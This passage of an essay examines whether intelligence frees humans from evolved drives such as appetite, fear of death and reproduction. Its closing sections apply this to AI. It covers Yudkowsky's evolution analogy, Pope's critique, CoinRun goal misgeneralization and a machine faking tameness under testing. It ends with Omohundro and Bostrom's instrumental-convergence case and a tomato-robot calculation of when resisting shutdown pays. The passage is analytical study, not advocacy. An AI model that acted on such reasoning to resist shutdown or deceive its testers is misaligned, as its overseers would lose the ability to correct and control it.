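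This goes further than restraint because the person struggles less against the drive, or not at all. It also contradicts the third step of the independence argument, since researchers used their intelligence to find a way to change the marks. But patients usually take the drug because they want to be healthier or look better, and they judge their appetite by those wants. Altering one drive therefore doesn't free them from all the others. The change may not last either. When a group of the patients stopped taking semaglutide, they regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year.

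## Fear of death

For more than two thousand years, philosophers have tried to argue people out of the fear of death. Their efforts are a good test of whether reasoning can remove a drive. But "fear of death" can mean several things, and reasoning may work on only some of them.

### Reflexes, dread and unfinished work

Animals have reflexes that keep them away from harm. A man trapped under water fights for air without having to think about death. His urge to breathe responds mainly to a proxy for danger, the carbon dioxide building up in his blood, much as the taste for sugar responds to a proxy for nourishment. Carbon dioxide usually builds up when he is short of oxygen. But if an aircraft slowly loses cabin pressure, its pilot keeps breathing out carbon dioxide as usual and may feel well, even cheerful, until he passes out from lack of oxygen.

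This alarm can work even when other fears don't. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues studied three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, including a woman who had shown no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. All three panicked when they inhaled air high in carbon dioxide.

A healthy man may lie awake dreading his own death even though nothing is threatening him. Unlike fear of immediate danger, this dread requires him to understand that death is permanent and will happen to him, which most children grasp by about the age of seven.

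People can also want to go on living to finish something. A woman halfway through compiling a dictionary may want ten more years to finish it, even if the thought of being dead doesn't trouble her. The philosopher Bernard Williams called desires like hers categorical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) explains, someone who wants to die may still want decent food while she is alive, but that desire gives her no reason to go on living. A father's desire for his daughter to have a good start in life does give him a reason, because he can help her only if he survives.

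Only this last wish follows from having goals, and it is why Bostrom and others expect machines with almost any goal to protect themselves. It lasts only as long as survival serves the goal. If the woman finished her dictionary, or found a better scholar to take it over, she would lose this reason to live, though she might still jump out of the way of a bus and lie awake at night.

### The argument that death is nothing to us

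The Greek philosopher Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, set out to remove the dread of being dead. His argument is roughly this:

1. Only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for us in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for us only if it causes such experiences.
3. The dead don't exist, so they have no experiences.
4. Therefore, being dead is not bad for us.

The argument doesn't apply to dying, which can hurt a great deal. Epicurus added that it is foolish to suffer now over death, which won't hurt when it comes.

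The Roman Epicurean Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura III*, compared the time after death with the time before birth. Nobody is distressed at having missed the wars between Rome and Carthage, and he thought we had no more reason to be distressed about missing what happens after we die.

O'Keefe, in *Achieving Tranquility*, distinguishes two kinds of fear in Epicurean thought. "Empty" fears rest on false beliefs, and people can get rid of them by correcting those beliefs. Natural fears, such as the fear of hunger or disease, rest on true beliefs, so people can only manage them, for instance by storing food. The dread of being dead is an empty fear, so a person who sees that death isn't bad should stop dreading it, as a child may stop fearing the monster under the bed after looking there.

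The best-known reply to Epicurus is Nagel's *Death* (1970), which argues that death is bad because of the life it takes away, and that a loss can be bad for someone who never feels it. Nagel imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. The man is well looked after and doesn't mind his condition, but most people would think something terrible had happened to him. To see why, we have to compare his life with the one he would otherwise have had. We can make the same comparison for the dead. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, so Keats lost many years of a kind that Tolstoy got to live.

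Nagel answers Lucretius by arguing that a man who dies at 40 could have lived longer but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been a different person. This is doubtful, since someone who grew from an embryo frozen for years could perhaps have been born years sooner. A simpler answer is that people's plans are about the future. An extra decade would help the woman finish her dictionary only if it were added to the end of her life rather than the start.

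An Epicurean can reply that more time adds nothing to a life already free from distress. O'Keefe compares this with health, since a person who stays healthy for longer doesn't become healthier. But most people would rather have twenty more good years than two, and the comparison gives them little reason to change their minds.

Nagel's reply to Epicurus seems right about why death can be bad, but it does little to justify dreading it. He agrees that the state of being dead is not bad, and says that almost anyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma that ended in death twenty years later. He defends the wish for more life. Someone convinced by Nagel has good reason to avoid danger and may reasonably be sad that life is short, but has no better reason than before to be horrified by nothingness.

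### Accepting the argument and still being afraid

Lucretius noticed that people could accept this reasoning and still be upset. He describes a man who says he will feel nothing after death, but hates the idea of his body rotting or being eaten by animals. Lucretius thinks the man unknowingly imagines himself standing beside the corpse and pitying it, so he hasn't fully accepted what he says.

That may be true of some people. But if we treat any remaining fear as proof that a person doesn't really accept the argument, no evidence could show that the argument fails to remove fear.

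Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested a related idea from Buddhism, which holds that no self persists from one moment to the next, so there is no lasting self for death to destroy. They surveyed Tibetan monastics in India, other Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. They asked people how similar they expected to be to their present selves at various times in the future, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The Americans' answers averaged 78.7 and the monastics' 6.1. All the monastics answered 0 for five years ahead, and 95% of them said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with death.

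The monastics were significantly more afraid of death than any other group, although Nichols and colleagues had expected them to be the least afraid. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer. Jarrett's *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?* (2018) reports that their fear of the self being annihilated was especially intense, even though the doctrine should have removed that fear in particular. Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death* reports the researchers' suggestion that the fear may be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to control.

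The study shows that people can sincerely report a belief that ought to remove a fear and still be afraid. It can't show that the belief has no effect, because nobody measured the monastics' fear before their training. They might have been even more frightened without it, or people who worry about death may be more likely to enter a monastery. Their training may also have made them think about death more than other people do. The Buddhist argument also differs from the Epicurean one, which doesn't deny that a living person has a lasting self.

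Epicurus thought his argument needed repeated practice, and told Menoeceus to go over it day and night, alone and with a friend. In 2018 Rachel Menzies and colleagues combined 15 randomised trials and found that psychological treatment reduced people's anxiety about death. Cognitive behaviour therapy, in which people often practise gradually facing what they fear, seemed to work best. So intelligence may help a frightened person find and follow a treatment, even if an argument alone would not calm them.

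There is very little evidence on whether more intelligent people fear death less. Nichols and colleagues didn't measure intelligence. Psychologists have mostly studied anxiety about death in relation to age, sex, religion and illness, and large studies that measure both intelligence and fear of death well in the same people are hard to find. More intelligent people might better understand Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to fear, but they might also be better at imagining a world without themselves, and nobody knows which matters more.

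### Ability and length of life

The evidence that people with higher cognitive ability live longer is far better. On 4 June 1947, nearly every child in Scotland who was born in 1936 took the same intelligence test at school. Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, traced 65,765 of them until the end of 2015, by which time 25,979 had died.

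The table gives some of their hazard ratios, which compare death rates among people still alive. A ratio of 0.75 means that at any given age, people with an IQ of 115 died of that cause at a 25% lower rate than people with an IQ of 100.

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio for 15 more IQ points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.81 |
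| Smoking-related cancers | 0.82 |
| Dementia | 0.84 |
| Other cancers | 0.96 |

*Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies that found a 24% lower risk of death from all causes for each additional 15 IQ points. If that ratio held at every age, Anna (IQ 115) would have about a 57% chance of outliving Beth (IQ 100), which is close to her chance of earning more than Beth. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* found that survival in the same Scottish group mostly rose with IQ across the whole range, not just at the low end.

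Clever children tend to come from richer homes, but childhood class seems to explain only a modest part of why they live longer. When Calvin and colleagues adjusted for the father's occupation, overcrowding at home and absence from school in a smaller sample of the children, the links between intelligence and death weakened by between 7 and 26%. These three measures leave out a great deal about a child's home, however, and *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* notes that few studies have examined children's early surroundings thoroughly.

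Adult circumstances may explain more. In another Scottish group, adjusting for smoking and adult social position weakened the links by 16 to 58%. Intelligence could still matter, since it may be one reason people get safer jobs or give up smoking. Calvin and colleagues cite research in which people with higher scores were more likely to quit.

Another explanation is that high IQ scores and long lives are both signs of a body that works well. Twin studies suggest that much of the link is genetic. Reaction times also predict death about as well as IQ does, and pressing a button quickly requires little foresight. But a sounder body should also protect people from cancers unrelated to smoking, and for these the hazard ratio was close to 1. Good health and good decisions probably both contribute, but nobody has settled how much each does.

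Accidents test foresight more directly. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argues that avoiding them is like taking an intelligence test, because people have to imagine what could go wrong and notice when it starts to. In research she cites on Australian men who had done national service, those with IQs between 80 and 85 died in road accidents about three times as often as those with IQs between 100 and 115. Some of this difference could be because the lower-scoring men drove older cars, drank more or spent longer on the road.

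In 2007 Gottfredson proposed that accidents had also helped human intelligence to evolve. Fire, blades and boats exposed people to new risks of accidental death, and those who were a little better at foreseeing danger would have left more descendants. This is plausible, but there are no measurements of intelligence from the Stone Age to check it against.

None of this shows that intelligent people want to live more than others do. A man may stop smoking because he understands the risks better than his brother does, even though both are equally afraid of lung cancer.

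### Terror management theory

If argument can't remove the dread of death, people may deal with it in other ways. The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that much of culture exists to protect people from this dread. Psychologists developed his idea into terror management theory. According to *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, the theory holds that awareness of death would make people too frightened to function without defences against it. Religion can offer them an afterlife, and belonging to a nation or writing a book can make them feel that something of them will last.

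The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will defend their culture more strongly. In the standard experiment, researchers ask some participants to write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to their bodies when they die. Others write about a neutral topic, such as watching television, or an unpleasant one, such as dental pain. After a distracting task, everyone might rate two essays, one that praises their country and one that criticises it. *Reminders of Mortality* explains that the distraction matters because the theory predicts an effect only when people are no longer consciously thinking about death.

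In an early experiment, published in 1989, American judges set bail for an imaginary woman accused of prostitution. Those who had first written about their own deaths set it at $455 on average, and the others at $50. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between thinking about death and the predicted reactions. With an effect of that size, about 70% of the time someone who had thought about death would react more strongly than someone who hadn't.

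The effect largely disappeared in a much bigger test. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues had 17 laboratories repeat a 1994 experiment that used American essays. The final analysis included 1,550 participants. Some laboratories followed the original researchers' advice and others designed their own version, but neither approach reproduced the finding.

Armand Chatard and colleagues had objected that an early version of the analysis departed from its plan by including laboratories with too few participants. Without those laboratories, they argued, the effect did appear where researchers had followed the experts' advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data in many different ways and found that most of the analyses counted against the effect. A small effect under particular conditions therefore remains possible, but one as large as that in the 2010 meta-analysis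 should have been easy to see.

Other replications have failed too. In *Are we truly special and unique?* (2019), Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues repeated an experiment in which thinking about death had made people prefer an essay that described humans as distinct from animals. They found no such effect among 128 volunteers. In *Not so terrifying after all?* (2023), Treger, Benau and Timko reported a set of failed replications.

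The early average was probably too high because journals tend to publish positive results. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, reviewed experiments on whether thinking about death makes people follow whichever social rule is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but different corrections for publication bias and flexible analysis lowered the estimate to between −0.36 and 0.15.

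Becker could still be right that the fear of death has shaped religion, because two minutes of writing about death may be too little to affect people who have known since childhood that they will die. But the experiments were the main scientific evidence for his theory, and without them the theory depends mostly on observations such as how many religions promise an afterlife. People might believe in an afterlife for other reasons, for example because they miss their parents and find it hard to think of them as gone.

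The biologists Ajit Varki and Danny Brower went further, conjecturing in *Denial* (2013) that the fear of death once held back the evolution of intelligence. They suggest that an animal clever enough to understand other minds would realise that it too was going to die, and would be too frightened to compete or raise young. In their view, humans overcame this fear because they evolved a capacity to deny unpleasant facts at about the same time as they came to understand other minds. This would explain why apes, elephants and dolphins haven't become as intelligent as people, despite having had millions of years to do so.

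There is no direct evidence for this. Large brains could also be rare because they need a lot of food and a long childhood. It is unclear whether understanding death would leave an animal helpless, since a moderate fear of it might make the animal more careful. Varki and Brower could reply that people are only moderately afraid because they are in denial, but it is hard to see how anyone could test that.

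### Dying for something

People sometimes go willingly to their deaths, so other motives can overcome all three kinds of fear. When a mother runs into a burning house for her child, she probably doesn't reason much. David Rand and Ziv Epstein (2014) collected statements from 51 people who had won medals for risking their lives to save others. Readers who rated the statements judged that most of these people had acted on intuition. People may not remember such moments accurately, but the accounts suggest one powerful impulse overcame another.

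Hamilton's rule explains how selection could favour such an impulse towards close relatives. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. But many of the medal recipients had saved strangers, so the impulse can operate in situations very different from those in which selection favoured it.

Soldiers have more time to think, and often die for people who aren't related to them. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) interviewed 179 Libyans who had joined the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. When asked which group they felt most deeply bound to, nearly half of the front-line fighters chose their fellow fighters over their families, compared with 28% of those in support roles. Fighting together may have created a bond that drew on the feelings people normally have for their relatives. The men may also have had political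 reasons to fight, but such a bond could help explain why they stayed when it became dangerous.

A hunger strike is harder to explain as an impulse, because the striker has to keep refusing food for weeks. In 1981 Bobby Sands and nine other Irish republicans starved to death in a prison in Northern Ireland, demanding to be treated as political prisoners. Sands lasted 66 days, which gave him plenty of time to reconsider. His plan depended on careful reasoning about how the government and the public would respond, and on his caring about events he would not live to see.

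If Hume was right, that reasoning could not have motivated Sands by itself. From it he could conclude that his death might help his cause, but he had to care about the cause already. Loyalty must also have made it harder for the strikers to stop, especially those who joined after their friends had died. Intelligence and social drives therefore both helped them resist hunger and fear, as they presumably did for the botanists in Leningrad.

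A goal that had given Sands a reason to live had become a reason to die, which could not have happened if he had valued survival only for its own sake. The hunger strike ended that October, after relatives of several of the remaining strikers had asked doctors to save the men once they lost consciousness.

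## Reproduction

An animal's survival spreads its genes only if it also reproduces or helps its relatives reproduce. Selection didn't make people want descendants for their own sake, but for most of history the desires it gave them led to children whether or not they were aiming for a large family.

### Wants that used to end in children

Without contraception, about 85% of young couples who have sex regularly conceive within a year, so people who wanted sex generally became parents. After the birth, the parents' attachment to the baby mattered more than their desire for sex, because human infants are helpless for years and parents who couldn't bear to hear them cry kept more of them alive.

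The desire for status also helped with reproduction, at least among men. In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined studies of 33 nonindustrial societies and found that men with more status, whether from hunting, wealth or political influence, tended to have more children. The correlation was only 0.19, but a small advantage is enough for selection if it lasts for many generations.

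Together these wants could produce very large families. The Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, rejected birth control, and in the early twentieth century their married women averaged about ten children.

Contraception lets people have sex without having babies. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960. Since then the average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five to a little over two, and in South Korea it was 0.75 in 2024.

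Modern contraceptives caused only part of the fall in family size. French couples were already having smaller families by about 1800, probably by withdrawal, and parents in many countries wanted fewer births once more of their children survived. The pill mainly made it easier for people to have the number of children they wanted.

Most people want children, and many want them for their own sake, but hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered the sperm donor Jonathan Meijer to stop donating to new parents after he had fathered at least 550 children. By the standard of fitness he is one of the most successful men alive, and it took him less effort than most parents put into raising one child. Few men have tried to copy him, and clinics often struggle to find donors.

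### Ability and family size

If people used their intelligence to increase their fitness, more intelligent people should have more children. In 1986 the American researcher Daniel Vining pointed out that socially successful people in modern societies do not have more children, and called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology" (quoted by Kanazawa). It is less of a problem if people execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness.

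Kanazawa (2014), in *Intelligence and childlessness*, used data on British people born in a single week of March 1958, who took eleven cognitive tests between the ages of 7 and 16. At 23, the women who intended never to have children had an average childhood IQ of 105.5, compared with 99.9 for the other women, and the men showed a similar difference. By 47, however, he found a link between childhood IQ and childlessness only among the women. An extra 15 IQ points lowered a woman's odds of having become a mother by 25%, or by 21% after adjustment for education, early earnings and family background. His figures imply that about 85 in 100 women with an IQ of 100 became mothers, compared with about 81 in 100 with an IQ of 115.

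To explain this, Kanazawa extends his theory about intelligence and new problems. He argues that intelligent people are also more likely to adopt values their ancestors could not have had, such as choosing to stay childless.

Kanazawa's theory is contested, and his own results for men went against it. It also depends heavily on which behaviours count as new. He classes theft as ancient and drinking alcohol as new, which fits his evidence that criminals have lower intelligence scores and heavy drinkers higher ones, but he could have defended other classifications if the evidence had been different.

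Education is a simpler explanation. Robert Retherford and William Sewell found that it accounted for the whole link between intelligence and family size in Wisconsin. In Britain, however, Kanazawa found that education made no difference once he allowed for intelligence. But when he adjusted for women's average lifetime earnings instead of their earnings at 23, the link with intelligence was no longer statistically significant. He replies that childless women earn more because they have more time for their careers. That is plausible, but it leaves it hard to tell whether careers prevent women from having children or childlessness helps their careers.

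Another difficulty is that more intelligent people have their children later. *Able But Unwilling* (Yong and Kanazawa, 2025) reports that British women from the same 1958 group had their first child at an average age of 27.9 if their IQ was above 125, and 21.5 if it was below 75. The correlation between women's IQ and their number of children was −0.34 at age 23 but only −0.20 at 33. Among men it shrank from −0.21 to −0.09. Yong and Kanazawa stopped counting children at 33, and in a similar American study at 29, when many of the most intelligent people had hardly started having them.

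Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, avoided this by waiting until the men were at least 45. They combined official records of births with the scores from Sweden's compulsory military test for a population of 779,146 men. Their results look like the reverse of the American ones:

| Group | Age when counting stopped | Children per person, IQ below about 75 | Children per person, IQ above about 125 |
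|---|---|---|---|
| American women | 29 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| American men | 29 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Swedish men | 45 or later | 1.41 | about 1.9 |

Much of the contrast comes from the age at which the researchers stopped counting. When Kolk and Barclay counted only the children born before the men turned 30, low-scoring men in Sweden also had about twice as many as high-scoring men.

The Swedish men with the lowest scores had fewer children mainly because about 40% of them had none, twice the proportion among men with average scores. Those who became fathers were, if anything, more likely than other fathers to have five or more. Family background doesn't explain the pattern, since men in the lowest group had about 0.6 fewer children than their brothers of average ability, and men in the highest group had about 0.1 more.

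The same pattern holds in Norway. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, studied 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981. Across those birth years, men's average number of children by age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5, but men with higher cognitive scores had more children throughout, again because so many of the lowest scorers had none.

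### Why men and women differ

Neither country routinely tested women for military service, so these records can't show whether more intelligent Scandinavian women also have more children. Studies of education suggest they may not. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* lists studies from the Nordic countries and the United States in which more educated men generally had more children and more educated women had fewer. Kolk and Barclay report that the negative link among women has since disappeared in Sweden.

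Economists explain such differences by pointing out that higher pay makes children easier to afford but also makes time away from work more expensive. If looking after a baby means giving up 1,000 hours of paid work, a parent on £12 an hour loses £12,000 and a parent on £60 an hour loses £60,000. Mothers have usually given up more of those hours than fathers, so a well-paid man could afford a larger family without losing much pay. He may also have found it easier to attract a partner. Cheap nurseries and long paid leave, which the Nordic countries provide, reduce the cost to mothers.

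Genetic studies support part of this account. They use polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 such scores for 409,629 British people. People whose scores predicted more education and higher earnings tended to have fewer children. The link was strongest among people who were poor, had left school early or had no partner at home. These people would find it hardest to pay someone else to look after a child. Among women who had their first child at 22 or later, those with scores predicting more education and higher earnings tended to have more children.

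Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, found something similar in 109,120 Icelanders. Each standard deviation increase in a woman's score for education went with 0.084 fewer children, or about 3% fewer, and a first child about seven months later. For men, it went with 0.054 fewer children. The differences in family size came almost entirely from very early parenthood, and disappeared when the researchers ignored children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger.

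An effect this small changes a population slowly. The score Kong and colleagues could measure implies a fall of about 0.04 IQ points per decade. They estimate that the fall could be 0.3 points if the genetic influences they couldn't measure behave the same way. During much of the twentieth century, average performance on IQ tests rose by about 3 points per decade, for reasons that most researchers think were environmental. The score Kong and colleagues used is for education rather than intelligence. They think it partly reflects patience and planning, which could by themselves lead people to delay having children.

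These findings don't show that intelligence makes people want fewer children. Kolk and Barclay think that many Swedish men with low scores may have wanted children but been unable to find a partner or afford a family. If so, greater ability helped other men get something they wanted and also increased their fitness. But this benefit ended at around average ability. Men in every group above the middle of the scale averaged 1.87 to 1.89 children, close to the two or three that most people say they want. If these men had wanted as many descendants as possible, the ablest would presumably have found ways to have many more.

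### Breeding cleverer flies and fish

Biologists can test whether better learning increases fitness by breeding animals for it. Around 2000 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki gave fruit flies orange-flavoured and pineapple-flavoured jelly to lay eggs on, and made one flavour bitter. A few hours later they offered the flies both flavours without the bitterness, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that hadn't been bitter earlier. They changed which flavour was bitter between generations, so a fly couldn't do well just by inheriting a taste for pineapple. After about 15 generations the flies had become much better at remembering which flavour to avoid.

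The improvement had drawbacks. When food was scarce, the larvae of the good learners competed less well than those of ordinary flies. In 2008 Joep Burger and colleagues reported that the good learners also lived about 15% shorter lives. Flies that other researchers had bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, which suggests that the two traits conflict. Since ordinary flies could improve so quickly, wild flies must already have had the genetic variation needed to learn better. Selection had presumably not favoured better learning because its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

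Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues bred guppies for brains that were large or small for their bodies. In 2013 they reported that after two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9%. Large-brained females were better at learning to distinguish two symbols from four for a food reward. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood.

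These fish lived in tanks without predators, where cleverness may have had little use. The researchers therefore put large- and small-brained guppies together in artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild. Over five months, large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones. Multiplying their relative survival by their relative brood size (1.135 × 0.81 ≈ 0.92) suggests they would still have left about 8% fewer young. This is a rough guess, since later broods may have differed less in size and longer-lived fish have more broods. Brain size made no difference to the males' survival, possibly because large-brained males were also more colourful and so easier for predators to see.

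Field studies of wild birds have had equally mixed results. Ella Cole and colleagues (2012) tested whether great tits from woods near Oxford could pull a lever to get food. The birds that succeeded laid more eggs but were also more likely to abandon their nests after the researchers trapped them there, and they raised no more chicks than the others. Among Australian magpies, Ben Ashton and colleagues (2018) found that females who did better on four cognitive tests raised more young. But Joah Madden and colleagues (2018) found that pheasants that were quick to unlearn an old rule tended to die sooner after release into the wild.

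Such studies can't show that cognition caused the difference, because a healthy, well-fed bird might be better at both solving puzzles and raising chicks. The breeding experiments are better evidence on this point, and they suggest that better cognition can help an animal get food or escape a predator without increasing the number of offspring it leaves.

### Evolution as a model of AI training

Some people who worry about advanced AI see the history of human reproduction as a warning. Yudkowsky has used it for many years, most recently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. The argument is roughly this:

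1. Natural selection shaped people by a single standard, fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as sex and sweet food.
3. When people became able to change their surroundings, they pursued those things in ways that did little for their fitness or reduced it.
4. Developers also shape an AI by adjusting it again and again to do better by some standard.
5. Therefore, a capable AI will probably want something other than what its developers trained it for, and will pursue it when it can.

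Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody could have predicted the details. Someone who knew only that selection favoured people who got enough energy would hardly have predicted diet drinks.

Natural selection could not have made people want fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what its developers and other people want, so training could in principle attach its motives to the right concept. However, learning what people want does not guarantee that the model will pursue it.

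### Eight billion people

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that people have done well by the standard of natural selection. He points out that there are now about eight billion people. There were probably a few million twelve thousand years ago, and there are only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees today. He thinks AI developers who got a result this good by their own standard would call it a success.

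However, a gene spreads by leaving more copies than its rivals, so a large population isn't quite what selection favours. If every family doubled in size, there would be twice as many people, but no gene would have gained on any other. Cannell could reply that total population is the more useful comparison, because developers care about results rather than rivalry between genes.

The human population grew so large mainly because fewer people died young as farming, sanitation and medicine improved. People wanted those improvements so that they could eat, stay well and keep their children alive, and satisfying these wants happened to increase the number of descendants too. With contraception, people can get what they want without having more descendants. The United Nations expects the population to peak at a little over ten billion in the 2080s and then decline.

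Selection may eventually favour people who want large families. But if 1% of people inherited this wish and had 10% more children as a result, it would take about 96 generations, or 2,400 years, to spread to 99%. People could invent many more things like the pill in that time. Cannell's figure shows that proxies can serve their original purpose very well for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so in an agent that keeps gaining new options faster than anyone corrects its wants.

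### Two kinds of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope, who helped to develop shard theory, objects instead to the comparison between selection and training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted event in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its good behaviour does not.

Natural selection adjusts only genes, and according to shard theory, each person learns most of what they want during their life. AI training adjusts a network's connections directly, as learning adjusts a brain's, so Pope thinks training is much more like a person's learning than like evolution.

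This changes the meaning of the standard examples, in which evolution trained people on the savannah and they misbehaved when they reached the city. Nobody alive today grew up on the prehistoric savannah. A child today likes ice cream because she has eaten it and her brain rewarded her for it. By analogy, an AI would learn to do something bad because its developers had rewarded it for doing so, and they could stop.

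Pope is right that evolution and training differ in this way, and the difference weakens any argument that relies on evolution alone, but it doesn't remove the problem. Just as the child's innate reward is a proxy for nourishment, developers have to use proxies, such as a person's opinion of an answer or a program's score on a test. If developers notice that something is wrong, they can see and change their proxies much faster than selection can change a taste for sugar. But Pope's theory also implies that, like the baby who came to want juice, a learner needn't end up wanting exactly what its rewards measure.

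Experiments on AI are better evidence than either analogy. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It still played skilfully, but it was pursuing a proxy that had always led to the coin during training.

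Yudkowsky's argument predicts this result, which occurred in the kind of training that Pope considers relevant. But the researchers found that the problem became much less common if they moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels. That supports Pope's view that what an AI learns to pursue depends on the details of its training, which developers control. The remedy was easy because the researchers already knew where pursuing the proxy would no longer lead to the coin. The developers of a more general system might not know this until the system was in use.

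Selective breeding may be a closer comparison to AI development than natural selection is, because breeders, like developers, know what they want and can check their results. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, choosing the ones that reacted best to people. Within about ten generations, 18% of the pups were eager for human company, whining for attention and licking the researchers' hands. Selection can produce animals that want roughly what the breeder hoped for, at least when the breeder selects for it directly. But Belyaev's team could judge a fox only by how it behaved when they were there, so a fox that merely acted tame during the test would have passed too. Foxes probably can't plan such a deception, but a machine that understood how its developers were testing it might.

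## Whether minds that did not evolve would have drives

Foxes, fish and people have drives because of what happened to their ancestors, but a machine has no ancestors that escaped predators or raised young. In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador concluded from this that people needn't fear a machine that wants to live or to rule. Their argument, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, is roughly this:

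1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It provides the means and not the goal.
2. Animals want to survive because natural selection built that instinct into their nervous systems.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Therefore, an intelligent machine will not want to survive or dominate unless people give it that goal.

The first premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although Zador and LeCun reject his fears. Both sides think a highly intelligent machine could lack every human desire, but they disagree about how it would behave.

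### Instincts without ancestors

Zador and LeCun compare clever animals to show that a desire for dominance doesn't come from intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. This is good evidence about dominance but little evidence about the desire to survive, since female elephants also run from danger.

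Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to studying the brain, made a similar case in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He distinguishes the "old brain", which produces hunger, fear and ambition, from the "new brain", or neocortex, which learns a model of the world. He compares this model to a map, which a general can use to plan an attack and a merchant can use to plan a trading journey. The map doesn't determine how it is used. Hawkins expects engineers to copy the new brain and leave out most of the old one.

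Hawkins's division resembles Byrnes's division between steering and learning subsystems. But a map does nothing by itself, so a machine that acts needs something in place of the old brain. Hawkins accepts this and says that designers will have to supply the goals. They can easily supply a simple drive. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, returns to its charger when its battery runs low, though it never evolved and presumably feels no hunger.

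It is harder to say whether a machine could come to protect itself when nobody intended it to. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, learns that the crew plan to disconnect it and kills all but one of them. As the survivor removes its memory modules, HAL pleads with him and says it is afraid. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that we shouldn't expect AI systems to develop an instinct for self-preservation unless we let them evolve through blind natural selection.

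Boudry, Zador and LeCun give a good reason to doubt that a machine would share HAL's fear. But a machine without that fear might still resist being switched off, because natural selection may not be the only thing that can make an agent protect itself. In the film, HAL also gives a reason other than fear, which is that the mission is too important to let the crew endanger it.

### A reason to stay switched on

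HAL's other reason doesn't require any instinct. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine built only to play chess would have a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom argued more generally that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by staying around, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental goals, including self-preservation.

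For example, suppose a farmer has a robot whose goal is to pick as many kilograms of tomatoes as possible today. It can pick 60 kg in the morning and 60 kg in the afternoon, but the farmer plans to switch it off at noon. The robot can pick all morning, or it can spend a third of the morning trying to block the switch, with a 70% chance of success.

If it picks all morning, it gets 60 kilograms. If it tries to block the switch, it gets 40 in the morning and an average of 42 in the afternoon (0.7 × 60), for a total of 82. The robot therefore has a reason to resist, although its goal mentions only tomatoes. In general, resisting is worthwhile when

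$$pG > c$$

Here p is the chance that resisting works, G is how much more the agent would achieve by staying on, and c is what it gives up to resist. For the robot, G is 60 and c is 20, so it should resist whenever p is above one in three.

Small changes to the goal or the situation remove this reason:

| What the robot wants | Kilograms that count if it accepts shutdown | Kilograms that count if it tries to block the switch |
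|---|---|---|
| As many tomatoes as possible today | 60 | 82 |
| The same, when a second robot will take over if the first is off | 120 | 100 |
| As many as possible before noon | 60 | 40 |
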